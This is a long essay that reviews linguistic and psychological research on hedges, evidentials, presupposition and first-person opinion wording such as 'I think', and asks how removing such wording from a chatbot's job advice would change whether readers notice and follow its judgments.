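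The students trusted the plain form most, rather than treating it as neutral because it has no indirect marker. This result is the most relevant to a ban on "I think". Masia (2020), in *Presupposition, assertion and the encoding of evidentiality in political discourse*, cites a similar finding by the linguist Martina Faller from Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru. Speakers can leave out the evidential, but doing so implies that they have first-hand knowledge.

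English has no such system, but a plain English statement still commits the speaker to its truth, which is why "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd. Deleting "I think" from "I think the Leeds job is better" therefore strengthens the speaker's commitment rather than making the sentence neutral. The Bulgarian percentages don't carry over to English, though, because the students were used to a grammar that made them expect a marker, and they were judging claims about where people would be, which anyone could check the next morning.

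### What "I think" adds to a sentence

Evidentials are easy to confuse with hedges. The linguist George Lakoff popularised the term "hedge" in the 1970s for words that make a description fuzzier or less fuzzy, such as "sort of" in "A penguin is sort of a bird". Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing, uses it for the ways writers avoid committing fully to a claim, as in "These results may indicate a problem".

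A user who asks about the Bristol contract might hear "The recruiter told me it's permanent", which gives a source and may be excellent evidence. "It's more or less permanent" hedges without giving a source. "There is a 90% chance that they will renew it" states a probability, and a speaker who has seen the employer's records can be fully committed to that figure.

In "I think it's permanent", the words "I think" suggest that the claim comes from the speaker's own reasoning, weaken the claim, and imply a probability below certainty. Linguists disagree about whether marking a claim's source can be separated from marking how certain the speaker is. In *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025), Chinese speakers judged how certain a speaker was of factual sentences, such as one saying that a bedroom door had opened, and of evaluations, such as one calling a dish delicious. Markers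 of inference, such as the Chinese for "I reckon", generally lowered the certainty they perceived.

Participants also perceived less certainty in the evaluations than in the factual sentences. The strength of the evidence in a sentence affected their answers for evaluations but not for facts. Fang and Li attribute this to people weighing the evidence themselves when they hear an evaluation but accepting the speaker's word on a fact. If so, some readers might treat "The Leeds job is better" with caution even without "I think". However, the experiments measured how certain the speaker seemed, not whether anyone came to agree.

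"I think" can also be mere politeness. Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, quote a peer reviewer who thinks "it would be good" for a paper to include some extra material. The reviewer is probably sure about wanting it, and "I think" makes the request sound less like an order. Deleting the phrase would make the request a little less polite, but it would hardly hide whose opinion it was, since everyone knows that a review contains the reviewer's opinions. Readers don't have the same expectation of a chatbot's answer to a question about two jobs.

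### Halliday's table

The linguist Michael Halliday classified English expressions of probability by two choices, which *From explicit to implicit orientation* sets out in detail. A speaker can present an estimate as their own, which Halliday calls subjective, or as a feature of the situation, which he calls objective. The speaker can also give the estimate a clause of its own (explicit) or place it inside the main clause (implicit). For a prediction about the Leeds job, the four combinations are:

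| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | **I think** Leeds will renew the contract | **It is likely that** Leeds will renew the contract |
| Implicit | Leeds **might** renew the contract | Leeds will **probably** renew the contract |

A speaker could arrive at any of these sentences by looking at the available facts and estimating the chance of renewal, though "might" is weaker than the others. "In my opinion" and "in all probability" fall between the two rows because each is longer than a single adverb but not a full clause.

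In a passage reproduced in *Expressions Of Probability In The Clause* (2020), Halliday and Christian Matthiessen write that speakers use the form "it is likely that" in order "to claim explicitly that the probability is objective". The grammar presents likelihood as a property of the renewal, much as "It is certain that two and two make four" presents certainty as a property of the sum. But the estimate may still be one speaker's guess, just as it is after "I think".

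"I think" is its own clause, but it is seldom the main point of the sentence. People say "I think it's going to rain, isn't it?" and not "I think it's going to rain, don't I?", because they are asking the listener to confirm that it will rain. This may be why deleting "I think" looks harmless to an editor, since the main point stays and only the speaker's connection to it is lost.

Geoff Thompson, another linguist in Halliday's tradition, describes the choice as a scale of how openly speakers accept responsibility for a view. At one end they make clear that the view is theirs, and at the other they make it "appear to be a quality of the event itself". On this account, replacing "I think" with "it is likely that" changes who seems responsible for the estimate but not the estimate itself.

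The table covers only probability, but English has similar options for verdicts. A chatbot that can't write "I think Leeds is the better choice" could write "It is clear that Leeds is the better choice" or "Leeds is clearly the better choice". Both remove the speaker and sound more certain than the original.

A filter that searches for "I think" would catch only some of the statements in one cell of the table, because English speakers can also say "My opinion is that" or "What I believe is". A filter that removed every first-person pronoun would catch these too, but would still miss the other three cells.

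Speakers can also mark an opinion as their own without using a pronoun. *From explicit to implicit orientation* gives a Chinese example in which someone says a perfume doesn't suit the listener and marks this as an opinion with words that literally mean "personal feel". In another example, the speaker gives an opinion and calls himself or herself "student". The study also finds that Chinese speakers can choose between subjective and objective wording only when they use the explicit forms. The same ban could therefore have different effects in Chinese and English.

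### When "it is likely" is accurate

Linguists disagree about where subjective wording ends and objective wording begins. *Subjective and objective modality* (Verstraete, 2001) counts four proposals for drawing this line in English verbs such as "may" and "must". One comes from John Lyons, who discusses the sentence "Alfred may be unmarried". If Alfred belongs to a community of ninety people and the speaker knows that some of them are unmarried, the possibility is a fact about the community, and one could even calculate it. If the speaker has no such information, "may" expresses only the speaker's uncertainty. The sentence is the same in both cases, so its grammar alone cannot show which one the speaker means.

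In Jan Nuyts's account, which Verstraete discusses, an estimate is subjective if only the speaker has the evidence for it, and objective if a wider group has the evidence and draws the same conclusion from it. If the Leeds employer has published figures showing that it renewed nine of its last ten contracts, "It is likely that Leeds will renew the contract" is accurate, and "I think" would make the evidence sound weaker than it is. If the chatbot is guessing from the friendly tone of the offer letter, "I think" is more accurate.

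### Words that evaluate without a pronoun

Most verdicts depend on evaluative words such as "better" rather than on probability. The simplest are words such as "tasty" and "fun", which linguists call predicates of personal taste. Glass (2024), in *The red dress is cute*, imagines Alice calling a dress cute and Bob disagreeing. Philosophers call this "faultless disagreement" because neither seems to be mistaken. If they disagreed about whether the dress was red, one of them would presumably be wrong.

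One common explanation is that "cute" always means cute according to somebody, whom linguists call the judge. When Alice says "This dress is cute", the judge is normally Alice, although no word in the sentence refers to her.

A quick test for evaluative words is to put them after "I find". "I find this soup tasty" is natural English, but "I find this contract two years long" is not, because the length of a contract doesn't depend on anyone's taste. "I find the Leeds job better" passes the test, so "The Leeds job is better" is also evaluative, although it contains no pronoun.

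Wording a verdict as a comparison doesn't make it factual either. Two people can disagree about whether a dress is expensive without either being wrong, because they have different ideas of what counts as a lot of money. If they disagree about whether it is more expensive than another dress, one of them is wrong, and they can check the price tags to find out who. But they can disagree about which dress is cuter without either being wrong. "The Leeds job is better" is a judgment of that kind if nobody has said what matters in a job. If the user has said that only salary counts, it is a factual comparison, like "more expensive".

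Glass takes a similar point from the linguist Tamara Vardomskaya, who argues that a word is subjective when people don't agree on what evidence would settle its use. "Obama won the debate" is an opinion about a performance, but "Sharon won the debate" can be a fact if a debating championship has declared her the winner. Freijedo Aduna and colleagues place evaluative language on a scale, with calling a paper "a joy to read" at the personal end. Saying that it has not "successfully demonstrated" an effect is less subjective, because researchers share standards for what counts as a demonstration. Impersonal wording can be accurate for that kind of criticism, and adding "I think" could wrongly suggest a matter of taste.

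Listeners also seem to distinguish between kinds of evaluative word. Fang and Li describe a Korean experiment in which participants imagined overhearing aliens call an unfamiliar thing tasty or healthy, and estimated how many of 100 aliens would agree. Whether the speaker's evidential marked direct experience, inference or hearsay affected the estimates for words like "healthy" but not for words like "tasty".

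Many readers can recognise an impersonal opinion when asked to look for one. Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, analyse ten statements that the Pew Research Center showed to 5,035 people in 2018. Five were opinions, such as "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient", and none mentioned a speaker. Between 68% and 80% of respondents correctly classified each one as an opinion, but only 35% got all five right. Pew didn't test versions with "I think", so we don't know how many more people would have recognised those. People reading a chatbot's answer also aren't usually asked to separate fact from opinion.

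Software can look for evaluative words instead of pronouns. Icard and colleagues' program, VAGO, uses a list of about 1,600 vague terms. It identified all five opinions but misclassified three of the five factual statements because they contained "significant", "highest" or "largest". It did not distinguish calling a form of government the "greatest", which is an opinion, from calling something the "largest" part of the US federal budget, which can be checked with arithmetic. A filter built this way would catch many judgments that a ban on "I think" misses, but it would also flag factual statements.

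### Impersonal judgments in reviews and speeches

Academic peer reviews contain many judgments that don't mention the reviewer, such as "The idea of the paper is elegant". Freijedo Aduna and colleagues compared human reviews from two AI conferences with reviews written by models including GPT-4o and Claude, and classified each sentence by its function.

| Type of sentence | Human reviews | AI reviews |
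|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| Question | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Suggestion | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Expression of feeling | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| None of these, such as a heading | 7.2% | 10.6% |

The human reviews also scored higher for subjectivity, and their scores varied more from sentence to sentence. The typical standard deviation within a review was 0.52 for humans and 0.40 for the models.

The models may have made the same criticisms as people but worded them as statements. Where a human reviewer might ask "Isn't this sentence redundant?", a model might write "This sentence is redundant". Or the models may have criticised less and summarised more, which would also raise the share of assertions. The classification can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't count pronouns or verdicts, and an assertion can begin with "I think". The models are also old, and the subjectivity scores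 come from software trained on Reddit posts, which read very differently from peer reviews.

The position of an evaluative word can also affect how easily a reader can object to it. In a large corpus of American English, Glass found that subjective adjectives come after the verb, as in "The dress is cute", more often than objective ones do. She attributes this to speakers putting debatable claims where listeners can easily challenge them. A speaker who says "the cute dress" takes the cuteness for granted and goes on to say something else. "The stronger offer, Leeds, also pays £3,000 more" puts the verdict "stronger" in this same position, where it is harder to challenge.

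Politicians often seem to presuppose their most debatable claims, treating them as already accepted, rather than assert them. Masia analysed political speeches in English, French and Italian, and found that speakers were likely to presuppose attacks on opponents and self-praise, and more likely to assert neutral information and their own positions. A politician who says "We will end this government's waste" asserts a plan and presupposes the waste, whereas one who says "This government wastes money" asserts the attack and invites a reply. Deleting first-person opinion phrases would change neither sentence.

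Masia argues that presupposing a claim weakens the speaker's commitment to it and discourages listeners from checking it. But the speeches show only what politicians said, not what their audiences noticed or believed. Some of the pattern may also have a more innocent explanation, because a politician addressing supporters may take an attack for granted when everyone in the room already agrees with it.

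## Experiments on how readers respond to personal and impersonal opinions

Glass and Masia both suggest that an opinion is harder to challenge when a sentence takes it for granted. Kaiser and Wang (2020), in *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, tested whether it is also harder to notice. They gave 36 American adults short texts, asked them to imagine reading these in a newspaper or on a news site, and had them rate each one from 1 (fact) to 6 (opinion). Each of the 20 test texts came in four versions, and each participant saw only one of the four:

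- "The orchestra was amazing. It included five prize-winning violinists."
- "The orchestra, which was amazing, included five prize-winning violinists."
- "The amazing orchestra included five prize-winning violinists."
- "The orchestra included five prize-winning violinists."

Participants rated "the amazing orchestra" as less opinion-like than "The orchestra was amazing" or "The orchestra, which was amazing", although all three versions call the orchestra amazing and mention the same violinists. But they rated it clearly more opinion-like than the version with no adjective. Putting "amazing" before the noun only partly hid the opinion. The average ratings don't show whether most readers became a little less sure they were reading an opinion or a few missed it altogether.

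Kaiser and Wang considered two explanations. Readers might notice an opinion more when it is the main point of the sentence, or when it is presented as new information. The version with "which was amazing" separates these explanations, because the opinion is an aside but may still be new to the reader. Its ratings did not differ reliably from those of "The orchestra was amazing", so newness seems to matter more. By contrast, "The amazing orchestra" presents the opinion as something the reader already knows.

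If the same holds for job advice, "Leeds, which is the stronger offer, also pays £3,000 more" should look about as much like an opinion as "Leeds is the stronger offer". "The stronger offer, Leeds, also pays £3,000 more" should look less like one.

A second experiment, with 32 people, used milder adjectives that leave less room for disagreement, as in "the wide bridge". The ratings were lower overall but followed the same pattern. A third, also with 32 people, used factual adjectives such as "wooden". All the ratings were close to the "fact" end, averaging 1.35 with no adjective and 1.55 for "The bridge was wooden". The position of the adjective made no reliable difference. So readers were reacting to the opinion and not just to an extra descriptive word.

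These participants were told to rate a text as opinion if it contained any opinion at all. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no such instructions and might miss more opinions. The experiments also compared impersonal sentences only with each other, so they can't show how much less often readers recognize an opinion when "I think the orchestra was amazing" becomes "The orchestra was amazing". Kaiser and Wang didn't ask whether anyone came to believe that the orchestra was amazing.

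### When opinion wording makes a fact look like an opinion

Making opinions easy to recognise also risks leading readers to see opinions where there are none. *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity* (Chuey, Luo and Markman, 2023) compares "Scientists know climate change is severe" with "Scientists believe climate change is severe". "Know" presupposes that climate change is severe, while "believe" leaves that open and may also suggest that the question has no right answer.

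The researchers tested this in six studies with about 2,000 people. Four of the studies used invented headlines on unfamiliar subjects. For example, some participants read "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets", while others read the same headline with "know" instead of "believe", or just "Tortoises are becoming more popular pets". Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the claim was to be true and how much it was a matter of fact rather than opinion.

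When the same people rated both whether a claim was true and whether it was a matter of fact, "believe" lowered both ratings compared with "know". That might have happened because answering one question affected their answer to the other, so in the next two studies each person answered only one. The choice of verb then had no detectable effect on whether people thought the claim was true, but it still strongly affected whether they saw it as a matter of fact. Headlines with no verb of knowing or believing seemed the most factual.

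Whether more people are buying tortoises is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what tortoise breeders believe. The word "believe" therefore gave readers a worse idea of what kind of question it was. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I think the Leeds contract runs for two years" could lead the user to treat the contract's length as debatable when the offer letter states it. Deleting "I think" would help there, as long as the chatbot had read the letter correctly. But deleting it from "I think the Leeds job is better" could make a judgment look like a fact stated in the letter.

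The other two studies used edited versions of real headlines about climate change. "Believe" again made claims look more like opinions than "understand", "say" or no verb did. People rated headlines with none of these verbs as less likely to be true than those with "believe" in one study, but more likely in the other.

Readers treated a claim introduced by "scientists say" much as they treated a plain statement, even though the phrase names a source just as "scientists believe" does. Attributing a view with "say" may therefore do little to mark it as a view.

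These experiments come closest in this section to measuring recognition and influence with the same sentences. For unfamiliar subjects, plain wording changed how factual a claim looked but not how many people accepted it, which resembles the "Hid the judgment" row in the table of invented results for the two job offers. But the claims were mostly factual, and the headlines reported other people's beliefs rather than the writer's own. The experiments also can't show whether the headlines changed anyone's mind, because no group rated the truth of the claims without reading a headline. If the headlines had no effect, changing the verb could hardly have made them more or less persuasive.

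### Whether taking a claim for granted makes it more persuasive

Two theories predict that readers accept a claim more easily when a sentence presupposes it. The linguist Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri argues that presupposing a claim presents it as already agreed, so readers give it less thought. The philosopher Marina Sbisà argues that to make sense of a sentence with an unfamiliar presupposition, readers have to add the presupposition to what they know, and that this brings them closer to the writer's view. Her theory predicts an advantage only when the presupposed claim is new to the reader.

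Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, tested Sbisà's prediction in three German experiments with 124, 83 and 76 participants. In one, an advert's slogan told readers to replace their plastic shampoo bottles with a brand's shampoo bars. Some versions of the slogan included the words "you too", which presuppose that other people are already doing it. The sentence before the slogan either mentioned environmentally minded customers who could make the switch or described only the product.

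The second experiment added "again" to claims about health products. For example, saying that capsules cover the daily need for iron "again" presupposes a shortage. The third experiment changed the verb in political statements. For example, members of parliament either "claim" or "reveal" that women earn less than men, and only "reveal" presupposes that the pay gap exists.

Participants rated each text on four seven-point scales, including how trustworthy it was and whether it motivated them to buy the product or reconsider their attitude. The table gives the estimated advantage of the presupposing version, in points on the averaged scale. Negative numbers mean the other version scored higher.

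| Wording that carries the presupposition | Earlier sentence gave little or no support | Earlier sentence supported it |
|---|---|---|
| "You too" | 0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "Again" | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| "Reveal" and similar verbs | 0.59 | 0.05 (not significant) |

People found the presupposing version more persuasive in all three experiments when the presupposed content was new, but the advantage disappeared or reversed when the earlier sentence had already supplied that content. Across both kinds of text, only the verbs made a significant difference. The slogans averaged 4.43 with "you too" and 4.37 without it, and 3.91 with "again" and 3.86 without it.

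"The stronger offer, Leeds" would normally tell the user something new, so it resembles the texts for which presupposing helped. But none of the three experiments tested an adjective before a noun, and the wordings they compared differed in other ways. "You too" addresses the reader directly, unlike the plain slogan. "Claim" can suggest that the politicians are wrong, so the advantage of "reveal" may partly reflect a negative effect of "claim".

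Thoma and colleagues also measured persuasiveness only by asking people to rate it. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people's ratings of how convincing they found the advice didn't match what they did with the money.

Eye-tracking in the third experiment gave some evidence against the idea that presuppositions persuade because readers barely think about them. People spent 3.8 seconds on the statements with verbs like "reveal" when the claim was new, and 2.6 seconds when the earlier sentence had prepared them for it. But they might have spent the extra time fitting the claim into what they knew rather than asking whether it was true.

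### Null and mixed results

In a different kind of test, presupposing a claim gave it no advantage. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, had 200 people read five short stories and then judge whether statements about them were true. One story concerned the Nazca lines, the huge ancient drawings in the Peruvian desert. Some readers saw a plain assertion that the lines had served as a solar calendar. Others saw sentences that presupposed it in different ways:

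| Wording | Credibility compared with the assertion |
|---|---|
| Many people "are still not aware that" the lines served as a calendar | About the same |
| "If the Nazca lines had not served as a solar calendar", the builders could not have predicted floods so well | About the same |
| The lines "did not continue to serve" as a calendar | Perhaps lower |
| The lines "did not serve as a solar calendar anymore" | Lower |

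The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, or the reverse. For the two wordings that did as well as the assertion, the data fitted no difference about three times better. For the wording with "anymore", they fitted a difference nearly 700 times better. The evidence on "continue" was weak. Presupposing a claim can therefore make it less believable than stating it, depending on the wording. People who knew something about the subject were less likely to accept false information, whether the text asserted or presupposed it.

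Presupposing a falsehood can still make it harder to notice. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition*, showed 86 Italian adults a cartoon in which a cat causes trouble in a bathroom, then played them sentences about it. The cartoon had no combs, but some participants heard "The cat did not like the combs", which presupposes that there were combs. Others heard a sentence stating that there were combs and that the cat didn't like them. Everyone could answer "true", "false" or "I don't know".

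The researchers scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and "I don't know" as 0. Presupposing a false object, such as the combs, lowered the average score by about 0.3 compared with asserting it. It made little difference whether the speaker stressed the false detail. In later work with children, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026) found that presuppositions misled people of every age they tested, and in some cases misled 10-year-olds more than adults.

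A week later, the adults answered questions about the cartoon again without rewatching it. This time, everyone heard the false details as plain assertions. People who had first heard a false event in a "when" clause, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", did worse than those who had first heard it asserted. For false objects, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Only six of the 20 sentences each participant heard in the first session tested the effect of wording, one for each combination of wording and type of detail. The results therefore depend heavily on a few examples.

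Giunta and colleagues designed the test partly to improve on a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. Loftus showed people a film with no school bus in it, then asked them either "Did you see a school bus in the film?" or "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, those asked about the children were more likely to say they had seen a bus. But that question also directs attention to the children, which could make the missing bus harder to notice even if the question didn't presuppose one.

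All of these false details are about what happened in a story or film. A reader can check and find that there was no bus, but no recording would settle whether the job in Leeds is better.

### Agreement with controversial opinions

The conference paper *Information Packaging and the Expressive Contribution of Evaluative Adjectives* comes closer to testing verdicts. In its experiment, people judged sentences about famous things, such as the Pyramids of Giza and Lady Gaga, as true or false. Each sentence combined an opinion with factual information, and some of the opinions were controversial, for example that the Colosseum is boring.

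People called sentences with controversial opinions false more often when the adjective came after the verb ("the Colosseum is boring") than when it came before the noun ("the boring Colosseum"). With the adjective after the verb, their answers split almost evenly between true and false.

Someone who reads that the boring Colosseum is in Rome may answer "true" because it is in Rome, so the answer doesn't show that they agreed it is boring. They may still have noticed the opinion. *Information Packaging and the Expressive Contribution of Evaluative Adjectives* suggests that people may have taken "boring" as an expression of how the speaker feels. They could then accept that the speaker is bored by the Colosseum while finding it fascinating themselves, and would have no reason to reject the sentence.

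Delogu and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025) have also studied agreement with controversial statements, comparing opinions presented as given with opinions presented as new. The conference paper cites their work as a manuscript in preparation and reports no figures from it, so we can't yet use it to decide which explanation is right. Asking people for their own view of the Colosseum before and after reading would be more informative than asking them whether a sentence was true.

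### Personal and general hedges

None of these experiments compares a speaker who says "I" with one who doesn't. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger, 2022) makes that comparison for hedges. Oba and Berger call a hedge personal if it contains "I", "me" or "my", as in "It seems to me like the problem is the battery", and general if it doesn't, as in "It seems like the problem is the battery".

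Oba and Berger predicted that the version with "to me" would persuade more than the general version, because a speaker who is willing to be personally associated with a claim seems more confident in it, and people tend to follow confident speakers. One could also expect the opposite, since "to me" limits the claim to one person's impression, and other people might see things differently.

In the first study, 15 people imagined shopping for a barbecue grill and read 26 versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill", each with a different hedge, such as "I'd guess" or "may". They rated how good the grill seemed and how likely they would be to buy it. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.86 for personal hedges and 4.53 for general ones, after adjusting for how likely each hedge made the claim sound. Hedges that made the claim sound more likely were also more persuasive.

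Another 21 people rated how confident the speaker seemed. Personal hedges scored higher on this too, and once the analysis accounted for perceived confidence, personal wording had no significant effect of its own. This fits Oba and Berger's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study measured perceived confidence rather than changing it independently of the wording.

This study's evidence is weak in other ways too. The comparison rests on 26 phrases, and the difference between personal and general ones was only just statistically significant. Every rater also read all 26 versions one after another, which would draw attention to small changes in wording, whereas people ordinarily see only one version.

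### What people chose

Two further experiments avoided that problem by showing each person only one version of a comment and giving them a real choice. In each experiment, 111 participants chose one of two articles to read. One article would take longer for the same pay, and it came with a favourable comment, supposedly from an earlier participant. Only the wording of the comment varied.

| Experiment | Comment | Chose the recommended article |
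|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Perspective | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Perspective | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Perspective | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" was far less effective than "I believe" or the plain statement. "Looks like" was also less effective than the plain statement. "Looks to me like" did 19 percentage points better than "Looks like", but with so few people this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.10).

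The comparison between "I believe" and the plain statement comes closest here to testing a ban on "I think". Equal shares of readers followed the recommendation in the two groups, but with about 37 people in each, the margin of error on the difference is around 22 percentage points. The experiment could have produced this tie even if deleting "I believe" raises or lowers the share of readers who follow the recommendation by 20 percentage points.

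Neither experiment included people who chose without seeing a comment. If 20% would have picked the longer article anyway, "I guess" had no effect, but if 40% would have, it made people less likely to pick it. The experiments also can't show how much of the 63% is due to the recommendation.

### Larger tests, and who is speaking

Oba and Berger repeated the comparison with 400 people, who rated a product of a kind they expected to buy, such as a blender or a lawn mower. Someone had supposedly called it excellent, using one of four hedges. The average ratings, again out of seven, were:

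| | General | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher likelihood | "Arguably": 4.73 | "I'd argue": 5.09 |
| Lower likelihood | "It feels like": 4.00 | "It feels to me like": 4.56 |

The personal version did better in both rows, but "Arguably", which is impersonal, did better than "It feels to me like". So a rewriting system that removed the first person could make a recommendation more persuasive if it also happened to choose a stronger hedge, even though removing the first person alone seems to make it less persuasive.

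The effect also depended on the speaker's experience. In an experiment with 456 people, a restaurant server recommended a dish with either "I feel like this is an excellent choice" or "It feels like this is an excellent choice". When the server had many years of experience, the personal version scored 5.37 and the general one 4.53. When the server was new to the job, the scores were 4.30 and 3.97. Readers seem to care more about a speaker's personal backing when they think the speaker knows the subject.

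The speaker's knowledge also affected how much the wording changed people's likelihood ratings. When a trusted mechanic assessed a used car, "Almost certainly, this car is in good shape" was rated 4.88, against 4.53 for "It feels like this car is in good shape". When the speaker knew little about cars, the two ratings were almost the same, even though people still thought the speaker sounded more confident with "almost certainly".

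Some of the general hedges sound unnatural in English, which may exaggerate the advantage of the personal ones. A server would rarely say "It feels like this is an excellent choice", and a customer might distrust the recommendation because it sounds strange. When the general hedge was "arguably", an ordinary word, the personal hedge had an advantage of 0.36 points, compared with 0.84 for the experienced server. But these were separate experiments about different products, so the difference may have other causes.

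Oba and Berger later published a version with Reihane Boghrati, *Effectively Communicating Uncertainty*, in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. They combine experiments with a machine-learning analysis of millions of online reviews, and again find that personal and higher-likelihood hedges persuade more. The experiments can show that the wording caused the difference. The reviews show whether the pattern holds in ordinary writing, but people who write "I believe" may differ from those who write "probably" in other ways that affect readers.

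According to the published research, hedging can also protect speakers from a backlash if they turn out to be wrong, without making them less persuasive. A speaker who changes "I believe" to a flat statement may therefore be no more persuasive and face more blame for mistakes.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can hedging make you a better communicator*, an article about the published research, reports that personal hedges gave a smaller advantage when the speaker was a brand, because confidence then mattered less. Brands could still benefit by speaking through humanlike agents. This exception could matter for chatbots, because readers might treat a chatbot's "it seems to me" as they treat a person's or as they treat a company's. Experiments with human speakers can't show which.

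### Older research on hedges and "powerless" language

Earlier researchers mostly treated hedges as a weakness. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the anthropologist William O'Barr studied more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony. He found that ordinary witnesses and defendants used more hedges, such as "I think" and "might", and more fillers, such as "uh", than judges and expert witnesses did. Researchers came to call this style powerless language, and experiments found that it made witnesses less credible and proposals less popular. Nancy Burrell and Randal Koper's 1998 meta-analysis of such studies concluded that powerless language tends to be less persuasive.

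Most of these experiments changed several features at once. A witness who says "Uh, I think, you know, it was maybe a blue car" sounds nervous, and the jury's doubts may have little to do with "I think". The findings therefore don't show the effect of removing only those two words.

Studies of hedges alone have produced conflicting results. Kevin Blankenship and Thomas Holtgraves found in 2005 that hedges made a message less persuasive, but Lawrence Hosman and Susan Siltanen found no effect in 2011. Oba and Berger attribute the conflict to treating all hedges as interchangeable. For example, Blankenship and Holtgraves compared a message containing six different hedges with one containing none, and another team put "probably" and "possibly" in the same message. If "I guess" makes a speaker much less persuasive and "I believe" has no effect, a study that mixes the two could find anything from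 a large drop in persuasiveness to none.

A single impersonal hedge can weaken a message. Verhoest and Verbrugge (2016) tested advertising claims on 211 people. Claims with "probably" were less persuasive, and made people less willing to buy, than claims with "undoubtedly" or a statement that 90% of customers were satisfied. The hedge also distracted people from the rest of the claim. This agrees with Oba and Berger's result for "Looks like", another impersonal hedge.

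Expressing doubt can also help a writer persuade. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which a restaurant reviewer persuaded readers more by sounding uncertain than certain when they believed the reviewer was a professional food critic. People expect experts to be sure of themselves, so a hesitant expert surprises them and they read more carefully. Careful reading helps the reviewer only if the arguments are good, so a critic with a weak case might do better to sound certain.

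Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles on how people respond when communicators admit uncertainty about science. Admitting that knowledge is incomplete made communicators seem slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations, and had no significant effect on people's attitudes. The gain in credibility would be hard to notice in a single conversation, but it is evidence against the idea that stating doubt always reduces an audience's trust in the speaker. However, scientists explaining research are in a different position from someone recommending a product.

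### Dropping "to me" and dropping "I think"

The effect of a ban on first-person judgment language would therefore depend on what the writer uses instead. Changing "It seems to me that Leeds is better" to "It seems that Leeds is better" removes the speaker but keeps the doubt. Oba and Berger's results suggest that this makes the recommendation less persuasive, because readers no longer see a sign that somebody endorses it. The evidence is fairly consistent for product ratings but weaker for actual choices.

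Changing "I think Leeds is better" to "Leeds is better" removes both the first person and the expression of doubt. The claim might become less persuasive because it is no longer attributed to anyone, or more persuasive because it no longer sounds hesitant. In the choice experiment with "I believe", these effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been small. The older research on powerless language gives some reason to expect an increase in influence, though that evidence comes mostly from studies that removed much more than "I think".

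The less confidence the original wording expresses, the more influence a bare assertion is likely to add. In the article experiment, replacing "I guess" with a bare assertion would have raised the share of participants who followed the recommendation from 20% to 63%. A chatbot that writes "I'd guess Leeds is better, but the letters don't say much about the work" gives the user good reason not to rely on its answer. If a filter changed this to "Leeds is better", many more people could be persuaded to take the job on the same evidence.

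A more careful filter could turn "I think Leeds is better" into "Leeds is probably better", which removes the first person but keeps the doubt. Judging by the results for "I'd argue" and "Arguably", this version would persuade slightly less than the original. It is also the change most likely to keep the recommendation in proportion to the evidence, because readers can still see that the writer is unsure.

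Any of these changes might make readers less likely to notice the verdict, but Oba and Berger did not ask whether people saw the comments as opinions. "It seems that Leeds is better" could be both less persuasive than "It seems to me that Leeds is better" and harder to recognise as someone's judgment. The rewrite would then weaken the judgment's influence and hide part of what remained.

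## Experiments that vary whether an AI says "I"

Oba and Berger studied only human speakers. When an AI says "I", readers may doubt that anyone is vouching for the claim. Only a few experiments have varied the pronoun in an AI's answers, and most changed how the AI expressed doubt or referred to itself rather than how it gave an opinion.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative of these experiments. It gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most participants also saw an answer from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They could follow the links in the answer or search the web themselves. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, so copying it every time was no better than guessing.

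The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group of 104 saw AI answers that opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". A group of 92 saw the same answers, but half of them opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A group of 94 saw impersonal doubt instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones were wrong.

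| | No AI | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The group without AI provides the baseline that Oba and Berger's choice experiments lacked. Its members gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time without seeing it, so the plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points. Answers in the first-person group raised it by 16.4 points, and answers in the impersonal group by 19.2. People without AI also got the most questions right, because nearly all of them searched the web, while the AI gave the other groups misleading answers half the time.

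### Why "significant" and "not significant" can mislead

Compared with expressing no doubt, first-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the word "I" made the difference, because even when two effects are nearly the same size, one can be statistically significant and the other not.

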